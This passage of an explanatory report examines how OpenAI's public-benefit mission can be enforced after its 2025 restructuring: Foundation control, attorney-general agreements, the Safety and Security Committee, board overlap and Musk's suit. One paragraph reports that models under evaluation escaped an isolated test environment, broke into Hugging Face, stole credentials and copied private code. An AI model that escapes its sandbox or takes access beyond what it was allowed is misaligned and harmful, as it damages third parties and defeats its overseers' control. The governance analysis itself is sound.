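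Other proposals would make the mission easier to test. Basis Point Insight argues that state law should require PBCs to commit to specific, measurable objectives with deadlines. Variant suggests that an AI company could promise in its charter to release its most advanced models only after a named safety evaluation. It would be much easier for a judge to check whether the evaluation had taken place than to decide whether a release had benefited humanity. But a named test can become outdated, and Tallarita warns that a company bound by too many fixed rules could not compete at the frontier.

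Gad Weiss, a fellow at NYU Law, told Lawfare that a structure that helps OpenAI attract capital and talent could also benefit society by making the company a stronger competitor. This concern about competitiveness would matter less if the same rules bound OpenAI's rivals. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* proposes requiring every AI company to become a benefit corporation, perhaps with a trust that must vote its shares in the public interest.

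Delaware could not impose such a rule on the whole industry, because companies can incorporate elsewhere. In 2024 the Court of Chancery let The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, move its incorporation to Nevada by a simple majority vote. The company's charter had a two-thirds voting rule, but the rule did not mention leaving the state.

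## The case that the nonprofit and the attorneys general can enforce the mission

OpenAI and the two attorneys general rely on the OpenAI Foundation and public officials, rather than stockholders, to protect the mission. The Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors, and the officials can take the Foundation to court. In May 2025 OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would be able to remove those directors "at any time, for any reason". With that power, the Foundation could replace the directors without having to prove that a decision was irrational or that a demand on the board was futile. Section 367 would then matter much less than critics suggest.

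### What the 2025 agreements require

California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated OpenAI's plans for about a year and a half. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he announced that he had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI prioritizes safety and uses charitable assets for their intended purpose.

The most important concession is the Foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. Other stockholders can also remove directors, but Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) say in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that this weaker power has "little bite". These stockholders need two thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold, they can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation picks the replacements. If votes matched the October 2025 shareholdings, Microsoft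 had more than a third of the non-Foundation votes, so the others could not have removed anyone without its support.

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N stock. After such a sale, it would probably hold too little stock to bring a Section 367 suit. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock, which would end the Foundation's control.

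The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General also required a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send California that contract but does not have to publish it.

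OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit, sell the company or its material assets, or create new stock with the right to vote on directors. The list does not include reincorporating in another state, as The Trade Desk did. But OpenAI Group's directors would normally have to approve such a move, and the Foundation appoints them.

Before the Foundation consents to a change of mission or control, or to a material cut in its Class N rights, it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. They cannot veto the change, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court, probably within those three weeks. California can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

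OpenAI Group publishes an annual report on the mission and must also make its senior staff available to meet California's officials every quarter. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement specifies no penalty for a breach, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. California signed it with the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. OpenAI Group is not a separate party, although many of the promises concern what it will do. If OpenAI Group failed to publish its annual report, California would most likely sue the nonprofit for not making it do so. No court has decided whether a judge could enforce the agreement directly against OpenAI Group.

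### The safety clause and the duty to balance

The charter's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues could cover much of OpenAI's business. The 2025 agreements treat every decision of the Safety and Security Committee as a safety and security issue, and Fried and Reiter expect such issues to arise in many AI projects.

The clause's wording leaves its relation to Delaware's PBC law unclear. In the text Fried and Reiter reproduce, directors apply the mission-only rule "having considered the appropriate balance" of the usual three interests. Directors who comply with the rule do not breach their fiduciary duties and cannot be held liable for complying.

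If the directors released a model early to avoid losing revenue, and the minutes recorded that reason, a stockholder with a single share might want to sue. Section 367's ownership threshold applies to suits enforcing the balancing requirement. The stockholder could argue that the threshold does not apply to this suit, because it would enforce the charter's ban on balancing revenue against safety. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract between a company and its stockholders, who can ordinarily sue over a breach however few shares they own.

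The directors would point to the phrase about "the appropriate balance". They could argue that the mission-only rule is how OpenAI Group balances the three interests on safety, and that a suit to enforce it must therefore meet the 2% threshold. No court has decided this question.

The answer could also affect what the stockholder might win. Section 365 strongly protects directors when they balance interests, and even when they fail to do so. If the safety clause falls outside the balancing requirement, directors who broke it might lose that protection. A deliberate breach could then count as bad faith and expose them to damages.

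If the board delayed a profitable model on safety grounds, an investor could also argue that the clause itself is void because it forbids the balancing that the statute requires. OpenAI could cite Section 141(a), the provision on directors' powers named in the California agreement. It could also argue that Section 365(a) applies to the management of the company as a whole, so OpenAI Group can balance the three interests overall while putting safety first where safety is at stake. Fried and Reiter treat the clause as binding, but no court has tested it against Section 365(a).

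Directors who favored safety would probably be protected even if a court struck down the clause. Fried and Reiter suggest that under the ordinary duty to balance, directors could give profit a weight of only 20%. But directors who favored profit would be protected too, and the one rule that forbids them to favor profit would be gone.

### How an attorney general could act

An attorney general can avoid the uncertainty over stockholder suits by acting through the Foundation. In the case of the early release, California's officials might learn of the decision at a quarterly meeting and ask the Foundation to respond. The SSC could demand safeguards or halt the release. The Foundation's board could remove the directors responsible or sue them under Section 367.

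If the Foundation refused to act, the attorney general could sue its directors for breaching their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain explained in November 2025 that, in principle, the attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation fails to remove directors who undermine the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

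OpenAI Group's investors would find it hard to stop the Foundation from putting the mission first. Fried and Reiter note that a controlling stockholder can owe duties to the company and its investors when it blocks a decision. But in a public benefit corporation, those duties also allow the stockholder to rank profit below the mission.

An attorney general would still find some promises much easier to enforce than others. A judge can easily establish whether OpenAI has published a report or given 21 days' notice. But to show that the Foundation should have dismissed a director, officials would have to challenge its board's judgment about people and technology, which the board could claim to know more about. Fried and Reiter also doubt that the attorneys general have "the will, the means or the political clout" to protect the public effectively.

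### The same people on both boards

By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September. If all 11 voted on whether to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, a majority would need six votes, so at least four people who sit on both boards would have to vote to dismiss their fellow directors or themselves.

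OpenAI says it chose overlapping boards to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who attend both boards' meetings learn more about the business than outsiders would, and the California agreement requires them to take annual training on their separate duties. But the overlap weakens the strongest part of OpenAI's case, because the people who can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors are mostly those same directors. The rule for the SSC is only slightly stricter, since the California agreement bars only its chair from sitting on OpenAI Group's board.

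Christiano's appointment may not satisfy the California agreement if a court reads it literally. The agreement required that within a year "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant a director in October 2025, someone already on both boards had to leave OpenAI Group's. OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. The Delaware Department of Justice described the commitment more loosely, as two directors who would not serve on both boards, and Christiano's arrival satisfies that description. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, accepts that his appointment met California's requirement too, but calls it the bare minimum.

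Several directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, directors Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The September review by Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

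These ties could make a director reluctant to slow OpenAI's growth or fall out with its management, though they do not show that anyone neglected the mission. The California agreement requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that company's own board decide whether a director's outside interests matter.

### The first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's case against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no pushback. The committee has therefore done more than approve whatever management proposed. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee made the two requests, and the SSC predates the restructuring, so the requests may not show how the new arrangement works.

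A harder test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 AI agents took part, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

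The intrusion happened during testing, so the SSC could not have prevented it by halting a release. The committee's wider authority covers how OpenAI develops models, and it could have used that authority if it had known about the earlier warning signs. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about those signs, but it had said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation.

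California's attorney general is also investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Besides acting under the 2025 agreement, the state can seek penalties under its AI safety law, SB 53, if OpenAI fails to follow its own published safety framework. It can do so without first persuading the Foundation to act.

In its September review, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments from the 2025 agreements.

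| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power to appoint directors; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; the SSC's approval right |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |
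| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the annual public report |

The campaigners had opposed the restructuring, yet they rated 13 of the 20 commitments as compliant or presumed compliant. They presumed compliance with eight of the 13 because outsiders could not check, for example, what happened at meetings with officials. The three potential breaches all concern whether the Foundation and the directors can put the mission first in practice. The review found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety".

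By early September, OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission, but the report was not yet late because the restructuring's first anniversary fell on 28 October. The campaigners asked OpenAI to explain in the report what the SSC had known before the intrusion and how it had used its powers. The agreement requires the report to demonstrate progress toward the mission but does not expressly require either explanation.

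### Musk's suit as a test of enforcement by a donor

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original commitments without an attorney general's help. Fried and Reiter record that he dropped a first suit in June 2024 and filed a similar one that August. O'Brien reported that he wanted the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

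Because the case was decided on timing, it did not establish whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether a donor who sued promptly could win. It does show how easily a donor can run out of time to sue, since a nonprofit may change gradually over several years while the donor waits for clear proof that it has abandoned its purpose. The verdict does not determine what the attorneys general can do, because they did not bring the suit.

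The trial made OpenAI's governance more transparent. Kolter's account of the delays, Taylor's description of the Foundation and details of directors' investments became public through the case. The private suit failed, but the public learned more about the SSC from it than from what OpenAI had volunteered under the 2025 agreements.

### The risk of enforcing the mission too strongly

Most critics fear that the Foundation will do too little, but Fried and Reiter warn that it might also do too much, harming investors and defeating its own mission. They call directors like the Foundation's "self-appointed mission guardians" because investors can neither choose nor remove them.

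Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000, leaving a largely independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it considered sales there inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by American states followed. Unilever then went against the board's wishes and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel.

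Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's 2023 dismissal. OpenAI's directors fired him at least partly out of concern for safety, but a staff revolt brought him back. Most of the directors lost their seats, and Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, two senior figures known for their concern about safety, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, and they argue that the 2025 structure leaves this risk largely in place.

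Two cases are a small sample, and the OpenAI example is open to dispute. The directors publicly said Altman was not "consistently candid" with them, which is a reason to dismiss a chief executive at any company. Murati and Sutskever might have left anyway. But an attorney general who forced the Foundation to dismiss OpenAI Group's leaders could face a similar staff revolt.

At Anthropic, a rival AI company, a trust can appoint directors to protect the mission, but Fried and Reiter explain that a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust. They think this "kill switch" makes a destructive conflict less likely, though it also makes the mission easier to override. OpenAI's investors have no such switch, which supports the claim that the Foundation's control is unusually strong.

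Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's current directors to repeat the events of 2023. Competitors have caught up, so slowing OpenAI down would do less for the public, and the Foundation gains from the company's profits. They think the directors may well be tempted in the near term to put growth before the mission. But in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that a governance structure must also work under future directors who are "not as congenial".
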